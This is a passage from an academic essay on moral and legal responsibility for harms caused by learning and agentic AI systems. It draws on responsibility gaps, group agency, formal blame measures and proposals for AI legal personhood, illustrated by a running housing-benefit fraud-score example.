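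Having an option with a higher avoidance potential is not enough to make someone responsible, however, because some options are too much to ask. Suppose a thief takes a driver's car at gunpoint and uses it in a bank robbery. The driver could have avoided contributing to the robbery by refusing, but we do not blame him for handing over the car to save his life. Braham and van Hees therefore count only *eligible* options, which are those we can reasonably demand of a person in her circumstances. On their account, a person is responsible for an outcome if she was a causal factor in it and had an eligible option with a higher avoidance potential.

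Reading the whole file may not be an eligible option for the caseworker, given her four-minute limit. But one eligible alternative is enough, and declining to confirm a file she has not read may count as one. The theory does not settle which of these options are eligible. Braham and van Hees acknowledge that they describe the structure of responsibility and leave the question of which demands are reasonable to a moral theory.

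The same question can decide whether anyone is responsible at all. In the tragedy of the commons, herders who share a pasture each profit from adding cattle, and they keep adding them until the grass is gone. If every herder helped exhaust the pasture and could reasonably have kept fewer animals, all of them are responsible, even though none could have saved the pasture alone. Braham and van Hees also rely on eligibility when they respond to the philosopher Philip Pettit, who claims that a group can be responsible when no member is. They object that he has not said whether the members could reasonably have voted differently.

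Braham and van Hees do not calculate amounts of responsibility, although they think the avoidance potential could be a natural basis for doing so. Their restraint seems wise because the number of feasible combinations depends on how finely we describe people's options. Splitting one option into two could change the count without changing anything in the world.

### Taking beliefs into account

Braham and van Hees simplify by assuming that everyone knows which combinations of choices lead to harm and is uncertain only about what the others will do. This assumption fits committees better than supply chains, where firms may know little about one another's work.

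Chockler and Halpern account for ignorance with a second measure, the degree of blame. This is a person's average degree of responsibility across the situations she considered possible before she acted, weighted by how likely she thought each one was. In their example, a firing squad has ten marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets, and nobody knows which one. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but if each marksman thinks all ten are equally likely to have the live bullets, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

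Suppose that, under the rule that the harm requires the caseworker's confirmation, the caseworker thought there was a 5% chance that the proposed stop was an error. If it was an error, her confirmation would be decisive and her degree of responsibility would be 1; otherwise, confirming would do no harm. Her degree of blame is 0.05 × 1 = 0.05. The director thought there was a 60% chance that everyone else would lapse, which would give the director a degree of responsibility of 1/3, and otherwise expected no harm. The director's degree of blame is 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.2.

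| | Degree of responsibility | Degree of blame |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworker | 1 | 0.05 |
| Director | 1/3 | 0.2 |

The caseworker is three times as responsible as the director, but the director is four times as much to blame. The person whose action made the most difference is therefore not necessarily the one who had the most reason to expect harm. Investigators who look only for the decisive step will identify the caseworker and may never ask what the director knew.

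But the reversal depends on whose beliefs we use. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor who gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. His degree of blame is 0 relative to what he believed. A lawyer could argue that he should have known about the well-documented side effect and checked the patient's blood pressure. His degree of blame is high relative to what the lawyer says he should have believed.

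In the agency's case, the earlier calculation found that about 86% of the people flagged by the score are honest. If the caseworker should have known this, her degree of blame rises from 0.05 to about 0.86, and she is again more to blame than the director. But it is hard to see how she could have known it unless someone told her, and the director was in a much better position to find out. The result depends almost entirely on what a caseworker ought to know about the system she works with, which the formula cannot be used to determine.

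The measure also gives a director less blame for a low cut-off if she expects all her colleagues to be careless than if she expects some of them to be careful, which is harder to defend. Suppose the director still thinks it 60% likely that everyone else will lapse, but in the remaining 40% of cases she expects the caseworker to confirm and just one other person to lapse. Her own lapse would be decisive in those remaining cases, so her degree of blame is 0.6 × 1/3 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.6. If she had been certain that everyone else would lapse, it would have been only 1/3. Most people would probably blame her more when she is certain, since someone who knows that the other safeguards will fail has more reason to be careful herself.

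Chockler and Halpern's definitions deliberately leave out people's intentions and the alternatives they had, and they do not claim to capture moral blame. A 5% risk of wrongly stopping a payment might be acceptable if every alternative were worse, but outrageous if a phone call to the tenant could have removed it. The degree of blame is 0.05 in both cases. To tell them apart, we need a condition like Braham and van Hees's, that the person had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise.

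### An impossibility theorem for people and AI agents

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, a preprint from April 2026, claim that in some systems no satisfactory allocation of responsibility exists. They consider groups of people and AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out many steps towards a goal without approval of each step. They propose four axioms for dividing responsibility for an outcome among the members of such a group:

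- **Attributability:** only those who had a causal effect on the outcome bear responsibility for it.
- **Foreseeability bound:** nobody's share exceeds the probability with which she could foresee that type of outcome, given what she did and knew.
- **Non-vacuity:** at least one member's share reaches some fixed minimum.
- **Completeness:** the shares add up to 1.

The theorem applies only if the group contains a feedback cycle that includes both humans and AI agents. In one of the preprint's invented examples, a diagnostic model passes its findings to a treatment recommender, a physician reviews the recommendation, and her updates go back to the diagnostic model. The housing-benefit example has no such cycle, because work passes in one direction, from the data supplier to the caseworker. It would have one if an AI agent adjusted its scoring based on the caseworker's confirmations.

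For their proof, Tibebu and Shemtaga measure each AI agent's independence by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1: how often it acts outside what its human supervisor would approve, and how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. They then take the lowest product among the agents in such cycles, here called Λ. They argue that nobody in the cycle can foresee its outcomes with a probability above 1 − Λ, because everyone's predictions depend on an agent whose behaviour is partly hidden.

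The foreseeability bound limits each member's share to at most 1 − Λ. The proof concerns outcomes that only members of the cycle can affect, so attributability rules out everyone else. If the smallest cycle has |C_min| members, their shares add up to at most |C_min| × (1 − Λ). Completeness requires a total of 1, which is impossible if Λ is greater than 1 − 1/|C_min|. For a cycle of three, this threshold is about 0.667. If Λ is 0.7, each member can bear at most 0.3, so the total is at most 0.9 and at least a tenth of the responsibility is unassigned.

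Tibebu and Shemtaga call the threshold the "accountability horizon", a term Cobbe, Veale and Singh use for something unrelated in supply chains. Tibebu and Shemtaga tested their results on 3,000 randomly generated groups. Responsibility was left over in every group with a suitable cycle and Λ above the threshold, and in no group with Λ below it. But the amount left over comes from the same formula as the threshold, so the two had to agree. As Tibebu and Shemtaga say, the simulations check that the model is consistent, not that it describes any real system.

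The result depends heavily on completeness. The contradiction follows from attributability, the foreseeability bound and completeness, without using non-vacuity. If completeness is dropped, the three members in the example could each bear 0.3 and satisfy the other axioms, as long as the minimum share is at most 0.3. Tibebu and Shemtaga reply that relaxing the axiom only moves the threshold. If only a fraction γ of responsibility has to be allocated, the threshold becomes 1 − γ/|C_min|. For a cycle of three, it rises to 0.7 if 90% has to be allocated and to about 0.83 if half does. This is correct, but as γ approaches 0 the threshold approaches 1, and the impossibility disappears for all but completely independent agents.

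Tibebu and Shemtaga give two reasons why the shares should add up to 1. The first is the legal principle that every actionable harm has a defendant, and the second is the NESS test, which they say divides up the whole of causal responsibility. The legal principle shows only that someone must be answerable in court, and when several wrongdoers are each liable for the full loss, the shares add up to more than 1. The second reason seems mistaken because all five contributors to the housing decision pass the NESS test, but the test does not determine how large each one's share is.

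The axioms can conflict even without AI. Suppose a man puts one bullet in a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, fires at a stranger and kills him. He could foresee the death with a probability of 1/6, so the foreseeability bound limits his responsibility to at most 1/6. Completeness requires it to be 1, since he acted alone. Few people would conclude that nobody is responsible for the other five sixths. The example also casts doubt on the preprint's claim that a satisfactory allocation always exists below the threshold or without a cycle. The proof of that claim assumes that the contributors' chances of foreseeing the outcome add up to at least 1, but here the total is only 1/6.

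The two axioms probably conflict because they suit different kinds of responsibility. A limit based on foresight makes sense for blame, but there is no reason to think blame comes in a fixed amount. Completeness makes sense for compensation, because the tenant's loss is a definite sum and somebody should pay all of it. The foresight limit need not apply to compensation, since the law can make an owner pay for a harm she could not foresee. Treating blame and liability separately may therefore avoid the contradiction.

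Satisfying all four axioms would not guarantee much either. The threshold rises with the size of the smallest cycle, from 0.5 for two members to 0.9 for ten, so responsibility is easier to allocate in full when the cycle is larger. This reverses the problem of many hands, because each new member can take on another small share. The shares can also go to AI agents. In the cycle of one physician and two AI models, an equal split would assign two thirds of the responsibility for a patient's death to software, which cannot pay compensation or apologise to the family.

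## Do learning systems leave harms for which nobody is responsible?

The calculations in the previous section began with a list of people who had been careless. That list may be empty when a machine that learned its own behavior causes harm. Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004), which gave the problem its name, that learning machines will cause harms for which nobody can justly be held responsible. Whether he was right depends mostly on whether a person who deploys a system they know is unpredictable is at fault for doing so.

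### Matthias's argument

Matthias begins with how people ordinarily assign responsibility for machines. If a machine works as its manual describes, the operator is responsible for what happens, and if it has a defect, the manufacturer is. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, unless the candle exploded. The manual (or common knowledge, for a candle) gives the user control because it lets him predict what the thing will do.

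Matthias thinks that learning machines break this arrangement. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is just to hold a person responsible for a harm only if she had enough control over what caused it. She must have known the relevant facts and been able to choose what to do in the light of them.
2. A machine that learns while in use changes its own behaviour, so neither its maker nor its user can predict or control what it will do in a particular situation.
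3. Some of what such machines do will cause harm.
4. There will therefore be harms for which it is unjust to hold anyone responsible.

He adds that society will not give up these machines, because tasks such as traffic control and medical diagnosis are too complicated for simpler machines.

One of his examples is a group of lifts that learns from the traffic in an office tower. The lifts leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. They use reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions and adjusts to the results. Some of these trials will be mistakes, and the manufacturer cannot rule them out without stopping the learning.

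The argument is weaker for systems that stop learning before release. A developer can test a fixed model in the form customers will use, although Matthias notes that tests are the only way to find out what a neural network has learned. His conclusion is also too broad because he treats moral and legal responsibility together. The law could make the manufacturer liable to the executive even if it was not at fault.

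### Sparrow's argument by elimination

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) asks who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon committed a war crime. He imagines an aircraft, directed by artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has not malfunctioned. It has reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, but they do not justify it. Sparrow considers three candidates for responsibility and rejects each.

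- **The programmers** are to blame if they were negligent. But they may have warned the army that the system could attack the wrong targets, and a system that learns from experience will make choices they neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares them to the parents of children who have left home.
- **The commander** accepted a risk when she sent the aircraft out, like an officer who fires long-range artillery. Sparrow thinks this comparison works if the weapon is merely unreliable. If it really chooses its own targets, her orders influence what it does without determining it, and at some point it becomes unfair to hold her responsible.
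- **The machine** could be responsible only if we could punish it, and Sparrow thinks punishment requires a capacity to suffer in a way that would move us. A machine like that would be a moral person, and sending it into battle would no longer spare a soldier's life.

His last premise, which comes from the ethics of war, is that someone must be able to bear responsibility for the deaths a war causes, because killing people when nobody can be held responsible treats them like vermin. He concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

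Sparrow accepts that the weapons of his time were still comparable to artillery. His argument is about machines independent enough to relieve people of responsibility but not developed enough to bear it themselves. To support the possibility of such machines, he gives the example of child soldiers, who are not responsible for what they do and whose commanders do not fully control them. But the example may support the opposite conclusion. An officer who gives a rifle to a ten-year-old seems more to blame for the deaths that follow than one who sends a trained adult, because he knew that the child could not judge what she was doing.

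### What learning adds to the problem of many hands

The problem of many hands can arise without a machine, because people can divide control and knowledge among themselves. If the five contributors to the housing decision had pooled what they knew, they could probably have foreseen that the score would wrongly flag tenants with irregular incomes. Pooling would not help in Matthias's cases, because nobody has the missing knowledge. Even an inventor who builds, trains and uses a learning machine alone could face his problem.

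A harm that even the group could not have foreseen also falls outside the strict definition of the problem of many hands. Sparrow adds an apparent decision-maker between the people and the harm, but this decision-maker cannot take the blame in their place.

Bureaucracies and companies already caused harms that were hard to blame on anyone, so Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, doubt that learning machines created the problem. They think AI produces new versions of it. An automated car, for example, may depend on its driver, its manufacturer, two software firms, data from other drivers and several public agencies, and its behaviour may change as new data arrive. Here, the division of knowledge among many parties and the unpredictability of the car's learning make each other worse.

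### Four responsibility gaps

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also argue that the phrase "responsibility gap" covers four problems, roughly gaps in blameworthiness, answerability, accountability and forward-looking responsibility.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame for the harm | An automated car has an avoidable crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
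| Moral accountability | The ability to explain one's reasons to others | A doctor cannot tell a patient why a diagnostic system reached its result |
| Public accountability | Public officials' ability to explain their decisions to a body that can judge them | A private contractor cannot or will not say why its software made mistakes about welfare benefits |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to fulfil it | A manager sincerely believes that reducing the harm her product does is not her job |

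Matthias and Sparrow were mostly concerned with culpability. The other responsibility gaps can arise from ordinary software. For instance, when an agency automates its decisions, discretion moves from caseworkers to the programmers who translate the law into code, and the public rarely sees their work.

Closing one responsibility gap can leave another open. Engineers may be able to reconstruct why a car crashed, and so give the victim an explanation, even if nobody could have predicted the crash. Conversely, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think a person can be culpable for what an opaque system does if she understood its limits and used it anyway.

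### Is control over deployment enough?

Johannes Himmelreich (2019) argues, against Sparrow, that the commander can be responsible, because controlling an outcome does not require controlling every step towards it. Suppose a commander knows that people in a village will probably die if she sends the weapon and will be safe if she does not. She controls whether they live, even if the weapon selects the targets. We already accept this reasoning for officers who command human soldiers without aiming their rifles. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, also looks to the military chain of command to determine who is responsible.

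The disagreement with Sparrow is about whether the machine's choice relieves the commander of responsibility for the deaths that result from the order. A competent adult's free choice sometimes seems to relieve those who acted before her. If I lend my neighbour a hammer and she attacks someone with it, she is responsible for the attack. But this is plausible partly because she can be blamed. Since Sparrow's machine cannot be blamed, it is unclear why its choice should relieve the commander.

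Himmelreich seems to have the better argument about control, but he sets aside the knowledge condition. A commander who had no reason to expect an attack on surrendering soldiers might still have an excuse.

### Is it a fault to deploy an unpredictable system?

Matthias mentions this question only in footnotes. He allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for *selling* learning lifts if it did not advertise the dangers properly, but he calls this "a different point". He also denies that statistics help, because knowing that 97% of lifts operate within 1% of their best performance is no guarantee against errors.

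This sets a much higher standard for foresight than Thompson's, which requires only that someone should have known that a certain *kind* of mistake was probable. The lifts' manufacturer could surely have known that they would sometimes leave a passenger waiting. Matthias's argument therefore seems to use two ideas of knowledge. It is plausible that responsibility requires some knowledge of the risks and that nobody can predict a learning machine's particular errors. But the responsibility gap follows only if responsibility requires predicting the particular error, which we do not demand of drivers or doctors.

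Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, turn this kind of objection into a general argument against responsibility gaps. They argue that no blame is missing in either of two kinds of case. In the first, everyone involved has a good excuse or justification, so the harm was an accident and there is no blame to assign. In the second, people lacked control at the time of the harm but are indirectly to blame because they could have prevented it earlier, like a drunk who could have stopped drinking.

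Suppose the housing agency replaces its fraud score with one that keeps learning from the caseworkers' confirmations. The director knows that nobody can predict how it will develop, and she releases it without a trial, a limit on the number of stopped payments or a quick way to restore them. She is to blame for the wrongful stops that follow, even though she could not have predicted which tenants would suffer. Now suppose she takes all these precautions and the new system is much more accurate than the old one. If it still harms a tenant in a way nobody had reason to suspect, it is hard to say what she did wrong.

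Whether deploying an unpredictable system is a fault therefore depends on the benefits, the alternatives and the precautions. One of Matthias's examples is a system that looks for lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. Its makers set it to err towards false alarms, because missing a cancer is worse. A wrong diagnosis harms a healthy patient, but withholding the system might have harmed more people. Matthias treats this as a case in which nobody can justly be held responsible. It could also be described as a justified decision to accept a foreseeable harm, a decision the makers should be able to explain to the patient.

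This reply to Matthias does not settle every case, because a learning system may cause a kind of harm that nobody imagined, even if people knew it might do something unexpected. Philosophers who think blame requires foreseeing the kind of harm that occurred will therefore find more responsibility gaps than those who think it requires only foreseeing some harm.

Indirect blame can also run into the problem of many hands. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that a commander or a car company's manager can be culpable for knowingly deploying a system whose behaviour nobody can sufficiently predict. They find this more controversial for developers, who have less power over the decision. In a large organisation, a procurement team may have chosen the system, a lawyer approved it and a board paid for it, each relying on the vendor's assurances. The agency's decision to deploy the system may then be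 as hard to trace to one person as the stopped payment.

### Do existing practices already cover these cases?

Daniel Tigard (2020) argues that technology does not create a responsibility gap, because the ways we hold people responsible are more varied than proponents of the gap assume. Even if nobody deserves blame for a harm, we can still ask people to explain themselves, put things right and behave differently in future.

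Matthias's own definition of responsibility gives Tigard some support. Matthias writes that a responsible person either should be able to explain her intentions when asked or is a fitting target of *reactive attitudes*, such as resentment and gratitude. The lift manufacturer can explain why it chose a system that learns, so any gap is mainly that the executive has nobody to resent. *Responsibility gaps and technology* suggests that a key question in this debate is the old one of how much the reactive attitudes matter to responsibility. Tigard's other practices leave out something that victims want if resentment is central to responsibility, but little may be missing if it is not.

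A more radical proposal is to extend some of these practices to machines. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, imagine an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers, outlives its owner and then harms someone. They compare it to a ship, which a court can seize and sell under maritime law if its owner is out of reach. Nobody has to believe that the ship is conscious. A court could similarly seize the agent's money.

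Sparrow considered docking a machine's wages or destroying it, and replied that this would not be punishment unless the machine suffered. Taking the machine's money could still compensate the victim, even if nobody deserved blame. But this works only if the machine has money, and a company might be tempted to give its riskiest work to a machine with very little.

### What would be bad about a gap?

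Peter Königs (2022) asks why we should worry about responsibility gaps even if they exist. He addresses the concerns that gaps would have bad consequences and that they would violate the ethics of war.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe several possible consequences when nobody is responsible for a harm. People who can easily avoid blame have less reason to be careful, and victims are less likely to receive compensation. People may also feel helpless if they have no one to direct their moral feelings at. Liability without fault could do much to encourage care and compensate victims, although Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that some companies can easily afford to pay. It would do less to relieve the feeling of helplessness.

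As Santoni de Sio and Mecacci report, Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argued in 2016 that we already accept some responsibility gaps. If a bridge collapses even though its builders took every reasonable precaution, for example, nobody is culpable. Simpson and Müller think a society may accept such gaps from AI if the technology reduces the overall risk, keeps the risk to each person low and is as safe as is technically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this assumes we know what reasonable precautions for AI would be. They also do not want engineers alone to decide this, and point out that courts have become less willing to let doctors define medical negligence.

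Apart from any consequences, Sparrow thinks that the relatives of people killed in war are entitled to know who is responsible and what that person's reasons were. This is a serious claim, but it probably does not outweigh the claim not to be killed. Suppose one weapon would kill ten civilians, with an officer to blame for each death, and another would kill two, with nobody to blame. Choosing the first in order to have someone to blame would kill eight more civilians. Anyone who still rejects the second weapon must think that having a responsible person matters a great deal in itself, and not only because it makes people more careful.

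In 2016, John Danaher identified a *retribution gap*. When something terrible happens, people want to punish someone who deserves it, but a robot is not a suitable target and its makers may not deserve punishment. The danger is that people will find a scapegoat. Even someone who sees no value in retribution has reason to worry about such gaps, because the desire for it may persist.

In 2022, Danaher argued that some responsibility gaps are worth having. Some decisions are tragic because every option wrongs someone or sacrifices something important. A doctor with one ventilator and two dying patients may be troubled by her choice for the rest of her life. If she asks a colleague to choose, the burden only moves to him, but a machine could make the choice without suffering from it. On this view, trying to find a person to blame for the machine's choice would defeat the purpose of delegating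 it.

Responsibility may not disappear in such a case, because someone at the hospital still has to approve the machine and its criteria. But deciding on a rule in advance may be much easier to bear than choosing between two people in front of you, so Danaher's argument could still succeed if the responsibility gap is only partial. The greater danger is that officials will present avoidable harms as tragic ones. In the housing-benefit example, the tenant's loss of her home was avoidable rather than tragic, because somebody could have opened her file.

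### Responsibility gaps and control gaps

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think the debate has concentrated on the wrong problem. In their view, autonomous machines are dangerous because of a *control gap*, a discrepancy between the causal control an agent exercises and the moral control it should have or imitate. Moral control is the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. A machine that can affect people's lives without anything like this ability exposes them to unacceptable risks.

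The agency's learning fraud score can trigger the loss of someone's income, but it does not reflect that an eviction is much worse than a few weeks of overpayment. If nothing else in the process makes up for this, there is a control gap even before any tenant is harmed. The gap would remain even if the director promised to take the blame for every future mistake. Conversely, a freak accident can happen when the risks were acceptable and there was no control gap.

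Veluwenkamp and Hindriks argue that we have a duty to close control gaps. They suggest making artificial agents into moral agents, giving people meaningful control over them, engineering them to be safer, or controlling them socially. This is a practical task that an agency can begin without first deciding who would be at fault.

Their denial that responsibility gaps exist is less secure, because it depends partly on how they define a gap. They count something as a gap only if an artificial agent did something for which blame is fitting and no human can be blamed for it. Someone who believes in gaps could use a looser definition that requires only that holding someone responsible *seems* called for. Veluwenkamp returned to the definition in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025), arguing that the current concept is defective and should be split into "epistemic responsibility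 gaps" and "control misalignments".

Closing a control gap also comes too late for a tenant who has already lost her home and wants to know why the agency used the system. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that the person who sets an AI agent's rules should be answerable for what it does, even if that person was not at fault, because they could have taken precautions earlier.

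## Who can answer when no individual is at fault?

If all five contributors to the housing decision took reasonable care, perhaps nobody deserves blame, but the tenant has still lost her home. She may want an explanation, an apology, money, and assurance that it will not happen to her neighbour. The agency might answer to her as an organisation. Some writers would let a court act against the machine itself, and others think a particular person can owe her an answer without having done anything wrong.

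### Organisations as group agents

An agency has money and outlasts its staff, so it is the obvious place for the tenant to turn. But it can answer for a decision in its own right only if it is more than a collection of employees. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that some organisations meet this condition. A group agent, in their sense, forms judgements about the world, has aims, and acts on its judgements to pursue those aims. Its procedures make this possible and can lead it to judgements that most of its members do not share.

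Voting shows how this can happen. Suppose the agency sends disputed cases to a panel of three. Under its rules, a payment should stop if and only if the income records are reliable and the score is accurate for tenants of this kind.

| | Are the records reliable? | Is the score accurate for such tenants? | Should the payment stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
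| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member's views are consistent. Two of the three members accept the first premise and two accept the second, but two reject the conclusion that follows from both. If the panel adopted every majority view, it would hold that the case meets both conditions for stopping the payment and that the payment should continue.

Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that it extends beyond majority voting. No procedure can guarantee complete and consistent verdicts on connected questions like these if it accepts every consistent set of opinions, gives all members equal weight, and applies the same rule to each question, using only the votes on that question.

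The panel can avoid this inconsistency by voting on fewer questions. If it votes only on the conclusion, the payment continues, but the panel has no agreed reason for continuing it, since most members think the records are reliable and most think the score is accurate. If it votes only on the premises, the payment stops and the panel can give its reasons, but two of its three members think the decision is wrong.

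Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, argues that any group with avowed purposes will face this dilemma and must reason at the level of the group to resolve it. A group's past decisions are premises for its later ones, and nobody could rely on an agency that let new votes contradict its earlier decisions. This does not require a mysterious group mind. Most of the panel's members may reject its verdict even though it follows entirely from their three votes and a rule for combining them.

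List and Pettit set three conditions for holding a group agent responsible. It must face a morally significant choice, be able to understand the choice and get evidence about it, and control which option it takes. The last condition looks difficult to meet, because only people can press buttons and sign letters. They answer with the example of a flask that cracks while water boils in it. One molecule breaks the glass, but the heat makes it almost certain that some molecule will. Similarly, an agency that rewards speed makes it almost certain that some caseworker will confirm a wrongful stop, whoever has the file.

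### Can a group be to blame when no member is?

Pettit's best-known example is a committee in an employee-owned firm that must decide whether to cut everyone's pay to buy a safety device. Its three members vote separately on whether the danger is serious, whether the device works, and whether the loss of pay is bearable, and the cut goes ahead if a majority says yes to each question. Each member says no to a different question and therefore opposes the cut, but every question passes by two votes to one, so the cut goes ahead.

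As Braham and van Hees report the argument, Pettit then imagines the spouses of the poorer workers complaining that the cut is unfair. Each member can reply that he opposed the cut and could not have foreseen where the procedure would lead. Pettit concludes that the spouses can blame only the group.

Braham and van Hees object that each member could have voted "no" on all three questions and so avoided helping to cause the pay cut. The members' responsibility therefore depends on whether we can reasonably demand that they vote against their sincere opinions. If we cannot, Pettit is right about this case. Braham and van Hees think such a demand is harder to justify when the members are experts judging facts than when they are weighing values or interests. They also mention Frank Hindriks's reply that it is always acceptable to vote for what is true, so we can hold members to account for their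 factual errors.

Hindriks's point covers more cases than it may seem to. Suppose the panel votes on the premises and wrongly stops the tenant's payment. Under the panel's rule, the stop can be wrong only if the records were unreliable or the score inaccurate, so at least two members must have voted for a false premise. If both premises were true, the stop was correct under the rule, and the complaint should go to whoever wrote the rule. Either way, there are individuals to question. They may have good excuses, such as misleading evidence, and it is possible that nobody is to blame only if they do.

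Pettit's claim is probably strongest when the evidence is scattered. One department of the agency knows that the income records are old, and another knows that the score needs current records. Each follows its instructions, and neither has reason to ask the other. The agency has all the information it needs and could have combined it, so it seems right to criticise the agency even if we would excuse every employee. Somebody may have designed the departments badly, but that person may have left years ago or had a good excuse too.

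Better voting rules are unlikely to remove the difficulty altogether. In *Voids or Fragmentation*, Braham and van Hees prove for a large class of situations that if a procedure has no dictator and always leaves someone responsible for the outcome, it must allow different people to be responsible for different features of that outcome. For the panel, this would mean that the tenant might always find someone to question, but one member might answer for the judgement about the records and another for the judgement about the score.

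Even where a group is to blame, Thompson objects to holding *only* the group responsible, because this ignores differences in what its members did. Thompson also argues that penalties encourage care only if they fall on conduct for which people could reasonably believe they are responsible, and a fine on the agency may mean little to a caseworker. Pettit thinks that if we could not blame groups, their members could arrange their affairs to profit from a harm while each remained blameless. These concerns are compatible, because we can blame the group to deter members from hiding behind its procedures and still examine individuals to deter them from hiding behind the group.

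As a group agent, the agency can compensate the tenant, tell her which premises it accepted, apologise formally and change its rules. In *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation*, Pettit argues that companies can be held responsible because they are "conversable", meaning roughly that others can reason with them and hold them to what they say. But an official letter of apology may not satisfy someone who wants another person to understand what happened to her.

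### Why a chain of firms is not a group agent

The data supplier, the developer, the integrator and the agency may each be a group agent, but they do not form one together because they have no procedure for combining what each knows into a shared judgement. Suppose the supplier knows that the records are old and the developer knows that the score fails with old records. If both were departments of one firm, a manager responsible for comparing their reports could conclude that the score is unsafe. In the chain, nobody has that responsibility, and no common body could act on the comparison.

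The chain also fails Pettit's test of being conversable. If the tenant asks why her payment stopped, the supplier can tell her about records and the developer about software, but neither can commit the others to anything. Their contracts coordinate deliveries and payments, but that does not make the chain an agent. The wheat market also coordinates many firms without being an agent that owes people apologies.

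The firms could change this by setting up a joint board that receives every test result, decides whether the score is safe and can withdraw it. Such a board might make them a group agent for this one purpose. Without a board, the agency can still agree to answer for the whole chain, because it chose the score and stopped the payment. The tenant would then have somewhere to complain, but the agency could explain only as much as its suppliers had told it.

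### Making the machine answer

Leibo and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue for treating some AI agents as legal persons, and compare an AI agent to a ship that a court can seize. They describe personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can separate, so an AI agent could face penalties and make contracts without having a vote.

A simpler rule would require every AI agent to have an identifiable owner. Leibo and colleagues think this would fail in some of the most important cases. The owner may have died or be hidden behind anonymous companies. If a court can find the owner, she may still argue that she did not control or foresee what the agent did. They conclude that the law needs a default status for agents without an owner.

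Leibo and colleagues suggest a modern version of the Roman *peculium*, a fund that a slave owner set aside for a slave to trade with. Regulators could require an AI agent to have registered capital or insurance, so that a court would have money to compensate the agent's victims.

The agent must also be unable to escape the penalty by copying itself and starting again under a new name. This is easier for software than for people, who cannot easily change their bodies or relationships. Leibo and colleagues therefore discuss registration, in which the developers of the large language models that power the agents would check each agent's credentials. One version would tie a permanent identity to each agent and revoke its registration if it did harm. Another would allow an agent to operate only within approved relationships, and would also penalise the supervising agents that should have stopped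 it. Both versions assume that the developers of the underlying models already behave well, which is a large assumption because critics worry about developers as well as owners.

The main objection to legal personhood for machines is that it would shield the people behind them. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned of this in 2017. The *peculium* illustrates the danger because, as Leibo and colleagues note, it capped the slave owner's liability at the value of the fund.

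A calculation with invented figures shows how such a cap could encourage recklessness. An operator can earn £50,000 by running an agent that has a 10% chance of causing £1 million of harm. The expected harm is £100,000, twice the profit, so the agent should not run. If the operator is liable for all of the harm, he has a financial reason not to run it. But if victims can claim only the £20,000 in the agent's own account, his expected loss is £2,000, and he can expect to gain £48,000 by running it. If the harm occurs, the victims are left with at least £980,000 in losses that nobody has to compensate.

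The law can avoid this by keeping the owner liable even when the agent has its own fund. It could also require enough insurance to cover the whole £1 million, for which an insurer who knew the odds would charge at least about £100,000. But the law can require an operator to buy insurance without making the machine a person. The case for personhood is therefore much stronger for agents that have no owner than for software bought by a benefits agency that can easily pay.

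Even with a well-funded agent, the tenant would receive little besides money. A system may generate a fluent account of its decision, but she would still have to find out whether it is accurate. Leibo and colleagues think that penalties could also lead an agent to correct its behaviour. Goetze (2022) responds to a similar proposal in *Mind the Gap* by comparing retraining a machine to retraining a dangerous dog. Retraining may usefully prevent further bites, but it does not hold the dog responsible. An apology from a machine that does not understand what it did wrong would not amount to taking responsibility either.

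### Moral entanglement

Goetze proposes that the people who build and use a system should take responsibility for the harm it causes, even if none of them is to blame. We already expect this of parents, for example. If a child angrily pours hot gravy over a cousin at a family dinner, we expect the parents to apologise, check that the cousin is unhurt and help clean up. If they merely blamed the child, as a stranger might, we would think they had failed to grasp something about being parents.

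Goetze explains such cases through *moral entanglement*. A person is morally entangled with someone or something else when it is unclear where her own agency ends and the other's behaviour begins. Parents, for example, have shaped their children, who still act for themselves. Employees are part of what their company does even when they had no say in it. If the other party causes harm, the entangled person has a reason to do some of what she would owe if the harm were her own fault. Weak entanglement gives her only this reason, but strong entanglement can create a duty, and ignoring that duty may be a further wrong.

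This applies to learning systems because people still make many of the choices that shape them. A system may work out its own rules from data, but an engineer chose the data, set the goal that training rewards and decided when to stop training. Goetze adds that computing professionals are often in the best position to anticipate harm and correct the system afterwards. If a military drone wrongly kills a child, the people who built it and authorised its use owe the family an apology, an account of what happened and, where possible, compensation. The engineers should also change the system or the way they develop it, or perhaps give up military work.

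Goetze rejects strict liability, which makes people pay for harm even when they are not at fault, as a solution to the same problem. It determines who must pay, but not how that person should regard what happened or how others should regard her. Entanglement helps with this, because an engineer can say that she did nothing wrong and still recognise that her work is part of the reason the tenant has no home.

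The account is less clear about how much each person owes. According to Goetze, entanglement is stronger when the connection matters more to a person's identity. An engineer who thinks of her work as just a job would then seem to owe less than a devoted colleague who wrote the same code. The argument about being well placed to prevent harm avoids this result, but it depends on a person's position, which has little to do with how she sees herself.

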